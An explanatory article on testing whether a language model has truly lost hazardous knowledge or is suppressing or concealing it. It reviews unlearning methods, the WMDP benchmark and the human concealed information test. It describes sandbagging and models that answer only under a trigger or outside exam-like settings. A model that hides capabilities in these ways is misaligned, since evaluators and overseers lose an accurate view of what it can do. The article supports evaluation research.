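# Testing whether an AI model has lost knowledge or is hiding it

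## Absent, suppressed and concealed knowledge

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns facts, including some they would rather it did not know, such as how to make a virus spread more easily or how to break into the controls of a power grid. Some developers therefore try *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned a chosen body of knowledge. Companies and government institutions also question models about dangerous subjects to judge how much they could help a malicious user. Both efforts are difficult because a model that fails a question may lack the answer or may have it and not produce it, and the failure looks the same.

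To tell these cases apart, researchers can rephrase the question or press harder, compare the scores the model assigns to right and wrong answers, read the numbers it computes internally, or train it a little further and see what knowledge returns. Psychologists have worked for decades on the related problem of testing whether people who deny knowing the details of a crime do know them.

### One score, four explanations

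Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions on a hazardous subject and gets 26 right. Blind guessing would average 25, and any score from 17 to 33 would be unsurprising, so a score of 26 is not evidence of knowledge. The model could still know some of the answers, even if it is not hiding anything. A model that knew six answers and guessed the other 94 would average 29.5, and would score 26 or lower about a quarter of the time.

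A model may never have learned the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced models close to this state. They filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training text, then trained models from scratch on the rest. The stricter version of the filter removed about 8 to 9% of all documents.

A model may also lack knowledge because somebody removed it after the model learned it. Complete removal would leave the model as if it had never learned the material, so *absence* covers both knowledge that was removed and knowledge that was never learned.

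*Suppressed* knowledge is still in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, but the model no longer produces it. The model fails to answer ordinary questions about this knowledge, though someone with a copy of the model may be able to recover the answers.

In *concealment*, the model can use the knowledge but gives the answers only under some conditions. It might answer correctly only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, or only when nothing in the prompt looks like an exam. *Sandbagging*, performing below one's real ability on an evaluation, is concealment in the setting that matters most to evaluators. Neither term has to imply a wish or a plan, since researchers can train a model to behave this way. Tests for concealment are new. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) adapted a method from criminal investigation partly because, as far as its authors knew, nobody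 had tried using existing ways of reading a model's internals to distinguish concealment from real removal.

### Weights, activations and probabilities

GPT-2 Small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has 124 million weights. To process a text, the model cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through 12 layers. Each layer uses its own weights to update the numbers. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its *activations*. Weights stay the same from one question to the next, while activations exist only for the text that the model is processing.

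No one can look up a fact in a model's weights as they would in a database. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes facts as spread over many weights and entangled with one another, so that changing one can disturb unrelated ones. This is the main reason knowledge is hard to remove and its removal is hard to check.

After its last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of a probability, in units called *nats*. A probability of one half is −0.69 nats, one quarter is −1.39, and each further nat downwards divides the probability by about 2.7. Logarithms distinguish very small probabilities that would otherwise all round to zero. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught GPT-2 Small the birth cities of invented people. A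 comparison model that had not been trained on some of these people gave their true cities an average of −9 nats, or about 1 in 8,000. Two models that had learned the cities and then had them suppressed averaged −28 and −46 nats, and −28 is less than one in a trillion. All three models would fail if asked for the cities, but the probabilities they assign differ widely.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. As in the original training, the computer measures the *loss*, which is high when the model gave little probability to the text that followed, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. Repeating this step is called *gradient descent*. *Gradient ascent* adjusts the weights in the opposite direction to raise the loss, and much of unlearning builds on it.

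In textbook form, the explanations for the 26 correct answers lead to different expectations:

| State of the knowledge | Do other prompts bring answers out? | Do the activations carry the answer? | Does fine-tuning on some of the facts bring back others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent (never learned, or fully removed) | No | No | No |
| Suppressed | Seldom | Often | Yes, and quickly |
| Concealed | Yes, if the prompt meets the condition | Usually | Yes |

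The table cannot distinguish a model that never learned the facts from one that has completely lost them. Telling them apart requires the training records. In practice, unlearning tends to leave traces, such as Kaleem's improbably low probabilities. Real models also do not always fit a single row.

Suppression has produced almost exactly the score in the worked case. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs and leaves all the weights unchanged, so everything the model learned is still in them. On four-option questions about cyberattacks, the method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 43.10% to 26.47%, and the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge hardly changed.

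### How unlearning methods work

Most methods start from two collections of text. The *forget set* holds the facts or texts that unlearning is meant to remove, and the *retain set* stands for everything the model should keep. Research on testing repeatedly uses three methods.

*Gradient difference* trains a model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text (gradient ascent on the forget set) while training it to predict the rest (gradient descent on the retain set). The ascent has no natural stopping point because it pushes as hard on an answer the model has already lost as on one it still gives. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that plain gradient ascent soon damages a model so badly that it produces gibberish.

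Zhang and colleagues proposed *negative preference optimisation* (NPO) to address the collapse that gradient ascent can cause. NPO treats each forget text as an example of a bad answer and trains the model to make it less probable. This training effect weakens as the text's probability falls relative to its probability under the original model. They proved, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

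*Representation misdirection* (RMU) trains a model so that its activations at one layer move towards a random direction when it processes hazardous text, but stay close to their original values when it processes harmless text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early form called CUT. Instead of a random direction, CUT used the activations for a prompt beginning "You are a novice at" minus those for one beginning "You are an expert at".

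None of these procedures checks whether the weights still hold the fact. Gradient difference and NPO reward a change in output probabilities, and RMU rewards a change in activations at one layer. A model can meet either objective by learning to block a fact that it still stores. Shankar and colleagues reviewed the main families of methods and concluded that none achieves forgetting in the strict sense, which requires the model to be equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

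### What it means for a model to know something

All this assumes that "the model knows the answer" has a definite meaning. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that can be computed. For each question, the method collects correct answers and plausible wrong ones, then pairs each correct answer with each wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. Two correct phrasings and five wrong answers make ten pairs, so a model that ranks eight of them correctly has a knowledge score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect knowledge. This is less arbitrary than judging a single reply, which can change with the wording of the question or the way the software picks words.

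But the definition depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues call knowledge *external* if the scores use only the model's output probabilities, and *internal* if they may use its activations. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier on separate questions to recognise correct answers from the activations. On about 1,700 factual questions, the internal score exceeded every external score in all three models tested. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. Measured knowledge therefore depends partly on the scoring method, even when nobody has tried to make the model forget anything.

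The same problem arises with absence, for which researchers use at least four standards. Knowledge might count as gone when ordinary prompts no longer produce it, when the activations contain no trace of it, when further training does not bring it back, or when the model is indistinguishable from a *never-taught reference*, a model trained the same way but without the forget set.

These standards have already led to opposite conclusions about one method, RMU, which seemed to remove knowledge when judged by outputs and a classifier but left most of it in place when judged by retraining. After Li and colleagues applied their early form of RMU, the models answered hazardous questions at close to the guessing rate, and a classifier trained on the activations did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would elicit the answer, using one question from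 each of two subjects. It failed after 2,500 steps, although it had succeeded on the original model in fewer than 50. On this evidence, the Center for AI Safety wrote in its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Later that year, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models after applying RMU and other unlearning methods, and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from the models' initial training.

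Such disagreement also occurs with methods other than RMU. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) survey ways to verify unlearning. They cite work in which a model passed one criterion and failed another, and they warn that a company could publish whichever result it prefers. The strictest standard they define, *exact unlearning*, requires an outcome statistically indistinguishable from that of training without the forgotten data.

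Even this standard is imperfect, because a model may generate content it was never shown. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman could still produce a recognisable Spiderman, because it generalises from the rest of its training data. Similarly, a model that was never trained on texts containing dangerous knowledge can still work out some of their content. It may also get the content from the prompt. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

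There is also no definitive record of what a model knows to check test results against. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes the ideal ground truth as a model trained from scratch on text that provably excludes the subject, but it had to substitute questions about invented authors, whose answers no model could know, and questions about Harry Potter, whose answers most models do know.

*Elicitation*, which covers any attempt to bring out what a model knows or can do, can prove that a model has knowledge but cannot by itself prove that the knowledge is absent. One correct answer is enough to show that the model has the knowledge, provided the model could not have guessed the answer and the test did not supply it. A correct pick among four options does not meet this standard, because it could be a guess. A failure shows only that one attempt did not work, and another prompt or more training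 might succeed. Gekhman and colleagues found such failures in ordinary models. For 9% of their questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, but the model did not produce that answer once in 1,000 tries.

Passing a test for leftover knowledge is weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) screened 820 models that had undergone unlearning. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

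### WMDP, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Much of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Specialists wrote the questions, which cover biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of over $200,000. The original paper reports 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, for a total of 3,668.

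WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy, because a public list of truly dangerous questions would help an attacker. Its questions cover knowledge that leads to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or is one component of it. Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge, as measured by multiple choice.

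Li and colleagues themselves note that a high score does not make a model unsafe, because building a weapon takes reasoning across many steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also cautions that differences on the chemistry questions do not directly establish differences in what a malicious user could do with a model. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four recent open models scored between 78% and 86% in biology, which leaves limited room for higher scores, and between 65% and 77% in chemistry. One of the four refused to answer 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions. Marking a refusal as a wrong answer lowers the score even if the model knows the answer.

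A flaw in the questions matters more for telling whether a model lacks knowledge or is hiding it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. When they gave three models the answer options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the set. The models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered text scored 40% and 41% on the full set. Without the 405 questions, they scored about 34%. That is still above the 25% expected from random guessing, which may reflect remaining clues, general biology or documents that the filter missed.

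A score of 26 out of 100 on these biology questions would be odd for a model that merely lacked the knowledge, because it should still benefit from the clues, as the filtered models did. Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% after the early form of RMU, well below the filtered models' 40%. The comparison is rough because the models and their training differ, but it suggests that the unlearning did something other than restore ignorance. It may have disrupted the model's handling of any text that looks like hazardous biology, including the clues. The guessing rate is the right baseline only for questions that a capable model cannot answer without the relevant knowledge, and the worked case above assumes questions of that kind.

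### Measuring how often a test errs

To find out how often a test for hidden knowledge goes wrong, one needs models whose true state is already known. Suppose somebody tries a test on 50 models that hold certain facts and 50 that do not, with these invented results:

| True state | Test reports knowledge | Test reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts present | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Facts absent | 5 | 45 | 50 |

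*Sensitivity* is the share of knowledge-holders that the test detects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-holders that it correctly identifies as lacking the knowledge, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Most tests give a score, which counts as a sign of knowledge if it is above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off detects more holders but also wrongly flags more non-holders.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. Suppose three models with the facts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without them score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The model with the facts scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the test does no better than chance.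 Values far below 0.5 are also informative, because they mean that positive cases tend to score lower than negative ones. When Kaleem compared the probability of the correct answer in unlearned and never-taught models, the AUROC was between 0.10 and 0.17. The unlearned models usually gave the correct answer a lower probability than the never-taught models did.

A screen for hidden knowledge can score well and still miss knowledge that has been suppressed. Yang and Yeung tried their screen on 45 combinations of model and training run. It rejected the model that plainly knew the facts in all 45 and accepted the never-taught reference in 44, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 98%. They then subtracted a fixed penalty from the knowing models' scores for the answers meant to be forgotten, which left the knowledge intact. The screen now passed 28 of the 45 as free of the knowledge,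 a sensitivity of 38%, because it detects answers that are more probable than they should be and the penalty had made them less probable.

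## How concealed knowledge is tested in people

Psychologists have been estimating error rates of this kind for people since 1959, when David Lykken measured how well volunteers' skin conducted electricity to find out which of them had taken part in a staged crime. Researchers now call his method the *concealed information test* (CIT), and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* adapted it to AI. The examiner presents a suspect with several possible details of a crime, only one of which is true, and the suspect denies knowing which one. If the suspect's body keeps responding differently to the true detail, the examiner infers that the suspect recognises it.

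An innocent person can recognise a detail of a crime. A bystander may have seen the crime, and a friend of the culprit may have heard about it. Suchotzki, Kakavand and Gamer pointed out in *Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* (2019) that investigators have to establish separately where the knowledge came from.

### Running a test

Japan is the only country whose police use the CIT widely. About 100 examiners there handle some 5,000 cases a year. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) describes their procedure in detail.

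Suppose a thief took a ring from a shop. The examiner first looks for details that the thief must have noticed and that an innocent person could not know, such as what the thief took, when, and from which part of the shop. The examiner then turns each detail into a question with four to six answers. For the stolen object, the decoys might be a necklace, an earring, a watch and a brooch. Each decoy should seem as likely as the ring to someone who knows nothing about the theft.

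The examiner then interviews the suspect and drops any detail that the suspect admits to knowing. The suspect also sees every item in advance and can say whether any matters to them for a reason unrelated to the crime. Someone who bought a watch last week may respond to the word "watch" without knowing anything about the crime, so the examiner replaces that item or discards the question.

Sensors record skin conductance (which rises with sweating), breathing, heart rate and the pulse in a finger. In a practice round, the suspect memorises the number on a playing card so that the examiner can see how this person responds to something they certainly recognise. During the test, the examiner names the items one at a time, 20 to 30 seconds apart, and goes through the list three to five times in different orders. Most examinations include four to seven questions. Recognition typically raises skin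 conductance, dampens breathing, slows the heart and shrinks the finger pulse.

Laboratories also use brain responses and reaction times. One brain response, the *P300*, is a rise in voltage that scalp electrodes detect roughly 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something relevant to them. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner note in *Decoding deception with the P300* that measuring it allows much faster testing than measuring sweating or heart rate.

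In the reaction-time version, participants press "yes" for a few words they have just memorised and "no" for everything else, including both the true details and the decoys. Suchotzki and colleagues had 27 young prisoners and 25 other young men imagine stealing a ring and a smartphone from a handbag. The prisoners took 1,033 milliseconds on average to press "no" for a true detail and 744 for a decoy. The other men took 1,017 and 786. Everyone in the experiment knew the details, so it could not measure how often the method would flag someone who did not know them.

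Japanese examiners mostly judge the recordings by eye, while researchers prefer a formula. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) describes the scoring rule that Lykken introduced. On each pass through the list, the true item earns two points if it draws the strongest response, one if it draws the second strongest and none otherwise. The examiner compares the average score with a cut-off. The rule is easy to apply, but a response three times as large as any other earns the same two points as one that is barely the largest.

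A *randomisation test* takes account of the size of the difference between responses to the true item and responses to the other items. If five items are shown five times each, there are 25 responses, five of them to the true item. A computer picks five of the 25 at random, treats them as the responses to the true item, and calculates how far their average lies from the average of the rest. It does this 1,000 times. If only 20 of the random picks give a difference at least as large as the real one, chance alone would produce such a difference about 2% of the time.

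### How often chance flags an ignorant person

An examiner using the CIT can calculate the false-positive rate before testing anybody, provided the decoys are good. For example, a test might have six questions, each with five equally plausible options. A person who knows nothing has a one-in-five chance of responding most strongly to the true item on each question. The chance of doing so on exactly four is 15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8², or 1.54%, because there are 15 ways to choose four questions out of six. Exactly five adds 0.15% and all six adds 0.01%. An examiner who requires at least four will therefore wrongly flag about 1.7% of people who know nothing.

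No such calculation exists for sensitivity, which depends on how reliably recognition produces the strongest response. If it did so 60% of the time (an invented figure), the choice of cut-off would have these effects:

| Strongest responses required, out of six | Ignorant people flagged | Knowledgeable people detected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.9% | 82% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 23% |

More questions make the test much more accurate. With twelve questions and a requirement of six, the examiner would flag 1.9% of people who lack the knowledge and 84% of those who have it.

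The test fails if the true item stands out. If the decoys are slightly dull and a person without the knowledge responds most strongly to the true item one time in three, the false-positive rate at a threshold of four out of six rises from 1.7% to 10%. WMDP has a similar flaw because the longest option is often the correct one.

### Recognition and lying

Most polygraph examinations outside Japan use the *comparison question test* (CQT), which is supposed to detect lying itself. The examiner asks questions about the crime ("Did you rob the shop last night?") and comparison questions ("Did you ever take something that did not belong to you?"). A stronger response to the questions about the crime counts as a sign of deception.

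Ben-Shakhar explained in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012) that no bodily response is specific to lying. An honest suspect also has good reason to react to an accusation of robbery. In a CIT, the same suspect may be just as frightened, but has no reason to react more strongly to the ring than to the brooch.

Ben-Shakhar reports that most researchers think the CQT has no scientific foundation, but most practitioners believe it is highly accurate. Experiments with staged crimes have generally supported the practitioners' view. Ben-Shakhar argues that these experiments are weak evidence about real suspects, who find the accusation far more threatening. An examiner who already suspects someone may also let that suspicion influence how they conduct and score the test. If the suspect then confesses under pressure, the test seems to have been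 right.

The CQT has the practical advantage of needing no secret details. By one 1990s estimate, the FBI could have used the CIT in only 13.1% of its polygraph cases, assuming that each required at least four questions. Ben-Shakhar finds this hard to reconcile with the thousands of CITs that Japanese police carry out every year and suspects that professional habit matters more. Only five of the 20 certified polygraph schools in the United States formally taught the CIT at the time.

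### Why recognition shows

The oldest explanation is the *orienting response*, the bodily changes that occur when something new or significant catches a person's attention. The ring is significant only to someone who knows about the theft. Ben-Shakhar lists several findings that fit this explanation: the difference between responses to true and false items grows when the true item is rarer, responses fade with repetition, and people who remember more details are easier to detect.

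An orienting response should slow the heart for one to five seconds, but in the CIT the slowing can last for 15. A second theory, *arousal inhibition*, attributes part of the effect to the person's attempt to stay calm. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues, 2026) links this effort to the slower heart rate and reduced breathing. Reaction times may involve another kind of inhibition, because a person who recognises a word has to hold back an automatic "yes" before pressing "no".

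Under the orienting theory, a person only has to recognise an item for the test to work, but under the inhibition theory they have to try to hide it. Some results that Knappe and colleagues collected suggest that hiding does contribute to detection. In one P300 experiment, the test detected 75% of 16 people who were deceiving the examiner and 44% of 18 who were telling the truth. In another, it detected all ten people in a deception condition and five of ten in a control condition. The groups are small, but if the pattern holds, the CIT will be less sensitive to knowledge that someone has no reason to conceal.

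### Accuracy in the laboratory

Lykken's first experiment used skin conductance alone. It detected 88% of the people who had carried out a staged crime and wrongly flagged none of the others. A year later Lykken tested 20 people on 25 details of their own lives and identified all 20 correctly.

Later results were less consistent. A 2003 meta-analysis by Ben-Shakhar and Eitan Elaad covered 80 laboratory studies of skin conductance with 5,198 participants. It found an average effect size, *d*, of 1.55, meaning that people with the knowledge scored on average 1.55 standard deviations above people without it. For staged crimes, the average effect size was 2.1. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* reports the same meta-analysis's results as a detection rate of 83% and a false-positive rate of 4%. A 2019 paper by Matsuda and colleagues cites an older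 pooled analysis of laboratory studies that found 4.1% false positives and 19.4% false negatives.

In 2014 Ewout Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and two others compared four measures. Elaad and Zvi (2019), in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test*, repeat its figures for the three bodily measures, and Knappe and colleagues its figure for the P300:

| Measure | Effect size (d) | AUROC |
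|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| Breathing | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| Heart rate | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| P300 | 1.89 | about 0.91 |

The AUROC for the P300 was converted from the effect size, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread. The P300 did better than skin conductance only when the true items were personal, such as the participant's own name, and not in staged crimes.

*The role of response conflict in concealed information detection with reaction times* reports an average effect size of 1.30 across 23 studies. This figure compares reaction times to true and false items, so it is not directly comparable to effect sizes that compare knowledgeable and ignorant people.

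Newer data have lowered the estimate for the P300. In August 2025 Knappe and colleagues pooled 54 experiments or experimental conditions and found an average effect size of 1.59, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.87. Results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly have an effect size anywhere from 0.31 (an AUROC of 0.59, barely better than guessing) to 2.87 (an AUROC of 0.98).

In many of these experiments, the researchers tested only people who had the knowledge and simulated ignorant participants by drawing random numbers. This assumes that an ignorant person responds to the true item exactly as they do to the others, which is part of what a test of specificity should check.

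In a June 2026 study by Celniak and colleagues, 20 participants followed instructions to break into a lecturer's office and copy exam questions, while 19 innocent participants waited without learning about the crime. A classifier trained on eye movements sorted 37 of the 39 correctly (94.9%). A polygraph expert who gave the same people a concealed information test was right in 88.2% of cases, excluding five people the expert could not classify. If those five count as errors, the expert was right about 30 of 39 (77%). The seven-person difference is promising for eye-tracking but far from conclusive.

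Most participants in this research are young, so the results may overstate how well the tests work. In *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity*, a January 2026 study of older adults, breathing did not distinguish known from unknown answers. Skin conductance did, but only 19 of the 28 participants gave usable recordings. In the general population, about one in four people shows no measurable skin response.

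### Accuracy with real suspects

When Ben-Shakhar reviewed the field in 2012, researchers had published just two studies of the CIT's accuracy in real criminal cases, both with suspects in Israeli police investigations. One recorded only skin conductance and had 2% false positives and 42% false negatives. The other also recorded breathing and had 5% false positives and 20% false negatives.

Of the two false-negative rates, only the 42% is much larger than the laboratory rates. The 20% is close to the 17% and 19% in the pooled laboratory studies, although Ben-Shakhar describes both as much larger. The false-positive rates also match the laboratory ones.

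The Israeli tests also used too few questions. Examiners asked each suspect an average of two in one study and 1.8 in the other, while researchers recommend at least five. With two questions, the simple rule above has no good cut-off. Requiring the strongest response to the true item on both questions would flag only 4% of ignorant people but detect only 36% of knowledgeable ones. Requiring it on at least one would detect 84% of knowledgeable people but flag 36% of ignorant ones. Every suspect had also just taken a CQT, so their responses may already have faded with repetition. In *Validity of the concealed information test in realistic contexts*, Elaad, who ran the studies, contrasts this use of the CIT during an interrogation with the Japanese practice of testing before interrogation.

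Data from Japan are limited, given its 5,000 cases a year. Matsuda and colleagues' 2012 review describes an analysis of 113 questions put to 38 suspects who, according to later investigation, had all known the true details. Skin conductance detected recognition on 52.5% of the questions, heart rate on 49.5%, breathing on 38.1% and finger pulse on 26.2%. Each rate is for a single measure on a single question, so a full examination should do better. The sample included no innocent suspects, so it cannot be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

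Researchers in field studies also struggle to establish who was guilty. They often rely on confessions, but a confession may depend on the test result. If detectives press harder on suspects who fail, the guilty ones will confess and be counted as correct detections. Guilty suspects who pass may be released without confessing and left out of the study, which will then report too few misses. Ben-Shakhar considers Japan the best place for better studies, because examiners there appear to work independently of the rest of the investigation and do not use the test to extract confessions.

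Some differences between laboratory and field may matter less than critics fear. Real suspects are under more stress and are more motivated to escape detection, but in experiments stress has not weakened the CIT, and motivation has tended to strengthen it. In *Emotional Arousal at Memory Encoding Enhanced P300 in the Concealed Information Test*, Osugi and Ohira (2018) upset some of their 21 participants with disturbing pictures before having all of them stab a pillow. The more aroused group later showed a larger P300 effect. Real suspects' bodily responses also follow the laboratory pattern and are sometimes larger. These findings can't replace an error rate measured in the field, because memory and secrecy also differ between the two settings.

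### Leaked and forgotten details

The false-positive rate of 1.7% assumes that innocent people do not know the true details. Suppose an innocent suspect has read about two of the six details in a newspaper and always responds most strongly to those. The suspect will then fail by responding most strongly to two more true details by chance, which raises the false-positive rate to 18%. With three leaked details, the rate is 49%.

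Ben-Shakhar describes two experiments in which the Concealed Information Test (CIT) could not distinguish culprits from informed innocents, who know details of the crime but did not commit it, immediately after a staged crime. It could after a delay, because the innocents had forgotten more. Researchers have also tried asking about actions instead of facts ("Did you kill him with a knife?"), reasoning that informed innocents could then answer truthfully. This significantly reduced false positives among informed innocents in one comparison, but only to 50%, and made no difference in another.

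The best protection against leaked details is to leave them out of the test. Japanese examiners urge detectives to request the test early, check press reports and the investigation record, and drop any item the suspect admits to recognising. Low false-positive rates in the Israeli studies suggest that little had leaked in those cases. In Japanese courts, lawyers who dispute the result of a Concealed Information Test (CIT) often ask whether the defendant could have learned the detail from rumours or during questioning, or guessed it.

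Forgetting causes the opposite error, in which a guilty person appears innocent. Laboratory participants often take the test minutes after a staged crime, and experimenters make sure they have memorised every detail. A real culprit may not have noticed a detail such as a picture on the wall, or may have forgotten it by the time of the test. In experiments that delayed the test by one or two weeks, people mainly forgot such peripheral details and still responded strongly to central ones, such as the weapon.

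Whether a detail was central or peripheral to a crime may affect brain responses less than it affects skin conductance. *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test* (Gamer and Berti, 2012) found this for the P300, a brain response, in 20 people tested a week after a staged crime. *Detecting Knowledge of Incidentally Acquired, Real-World Memories Using a P300-Based Concealed-Information Test* (Meixner and Rosenfeld, 2014) used details from participants' own everyday activities, which nobody had told them to memorise. The P300 correctly separated all 12 people who saw such details from the 12 who did not. That is impressive for incidental memories, but detecting all 12 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22%.

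### Attempts to defeat the test

*Countermeasures* are deliberate attempts by a suspect to change their own responses. They can mainly reduce the test's sensitivity, because they are meant to make a knowledgeable person look ignorant.

Countermeasures weaken some measures more than others. Elaad and Zvi reviewed experiments on bodily responses and found that skin conductance usually suffered more than breathing. Japanese examiners record several measures at once partly because of such differences. In all the later experiments Elaad and Zvi reviewed, however, people with the knowledge still responded more strongly to the true items than uninformed innocents did. Eye movements may also hold up. *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* (Delmas, Ciocan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier told familiar from unfamiliar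 faces with over 88% accuracy even when participants were trying to defeat it.

The early form of the P300 test was vulnerable to countermeasures. They cut detection from 82% to 18% in one experiment that Knappe and colleagues collected, and from 47% to between 11% and 27% in another. They also cut the accuracy of brain scanning from 100% to 33% in an experiment that Ben-Shakhar cites.

In a newer P300 procedure, the *complex trial protocol*, participants first acknowledge each item, then get a separate task about a second later. In one experiment using this protocol, detection fell from 100% to between 71% and 92%, depending on how much participants used countermeasures. In the analysis by Knappe and colleagues, countermeasures lowered the effect size by about 1.05 under the old procedure, but the new one offset all of that loss on average. Much of the evidence for the new procedure comes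 from the laboratory that invented it, and in 2012 Ben-Shakhar called for others to replicate it.

### The claims for brain fingerprinting

*Brain fingerprinting*, a form of P300 testing that Lawrence Farwell developed and markets, comes with claims of near-perfect accuracy. It adds items that the suspect is known to recognise. A computer then checks whether the brain's response to the true crime details is more like its response to these familiar items or to the decoys. If neither match is clear enough, the result is "indeterminate".

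*Brain fingerprinting field studies comparing P300-MERMER and P300 brainwave responses* (Farwell, Richardson and Richardson, 2012) reports no errors or indeterminate results in 76 tests. Some tests concerned real crimes, and others concerned knowledge that only FBI agents or bomb experts would have. Some participants were offered $100,000 if they beat the test. *Brain fingerprinting classification concealed information test detects US Navy military medical information* (Farwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2014) also reports no errors, with 16 experts in military medicine and 14 other people. The usual method of analysis, testing whether the true items drew larger responses than the decoys, had an error rate of 20% on the same recordings.

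Several leading CIT researchers reject these claims. Meijer, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2012), in *A comment on Farwell (2012)*, said that Farwell's review was misleading and misrepresented the technology's scientific status. *Concealed information detection, brain fingerprinting and the P300* tallies the results of the three earlier experiments behind the claims. They had 30 participants in all, many of whom took the test twice, once about something they knew and once about something they did not. Of the 54 results, 48 were correct and six were indeterminate, so the error rate is 0% only if the indeterminate results are excluded.

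Farwell responds that other laboratories get worse results because they depart from the 20 standards that define brain fingerprinting, and that independent researchers who followed similar methods have replicated the findings. The standards may well matter, but 76 tests without an error are compatible with a true error rate of nearly 4%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 error-free tests. Farwell's company also has a commercial interest in the results, so large trials by outsiders would be stronger evidence than more trials by his group.

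### Searching for an unknown answer

Laboratory researchers usually combine the results from all the questions into one verdict on whether a person knows about the crime. Japanese examiners judge each question separately and leave the question of guilt to detectives. A suspect who recognises the time and place of a theft but not where the stolen ring had been may only have driven the getaway car. The Supreme Court of Japan admitted polygraph results as evidence in 1968, but courts discuss only a few such results a year, and police mainly use the test to guide investigations.

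This approach also allows a *searching CIT*, in which the examiner does not know the right answer either. If a woman is missing, the examiner can name five cities to a suspect, add "another city" as a sixth option, and see whether one draws an unusual response. Detectives can use that response to decide where to look first.

Such a test is harder to score. Some item always draws the strongest response, even in a person who knows nothing, so the examiner has to demand a larger difference. Matsuda and colleagues showed the cost in 2019 with recordings from 152 people, 80 of whom had stolen a ring in a staged crime. They scored the recordings once as if the examiner knew the answer and once as if not. The rates of detection and clearance below leave out inconclusive results:

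| Scoring | Inconclusive | Knowledgeable people detected | Ignorant people cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer known, strict cut-offs | 44.7% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Answer known, looser cut-offs | 20.4% | 86.4% | 94.6% |
| Searching, by size of the difference | 54.6% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Searching, by randomisation test | 44.1% | 79.6% | 91.7% |

Thirty-six Japanese examiners who judged the same recordings by eye, without knowing who had stolen the ring, did about as well as the looser cut-offs. Matsuda and colleagues chose the cut-offs using these same recordings and caution that others need to check them on new recordings. The figures would probably be somewhat worse for real suspects.

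Ben-Shakhar describes a P300 experiment in which a searching CIT detected 10 of 12 people who had planned a mock terrorist attack and wrongly flagged nobody. However, it identified only 21 of the 36 details they knew. Testing several suspects together can help, because those who share a secret will respond to the same items. Researchers who reanalysed older recordings this way could usually find the true details if at least two people in the group, and preferably five, knew them.

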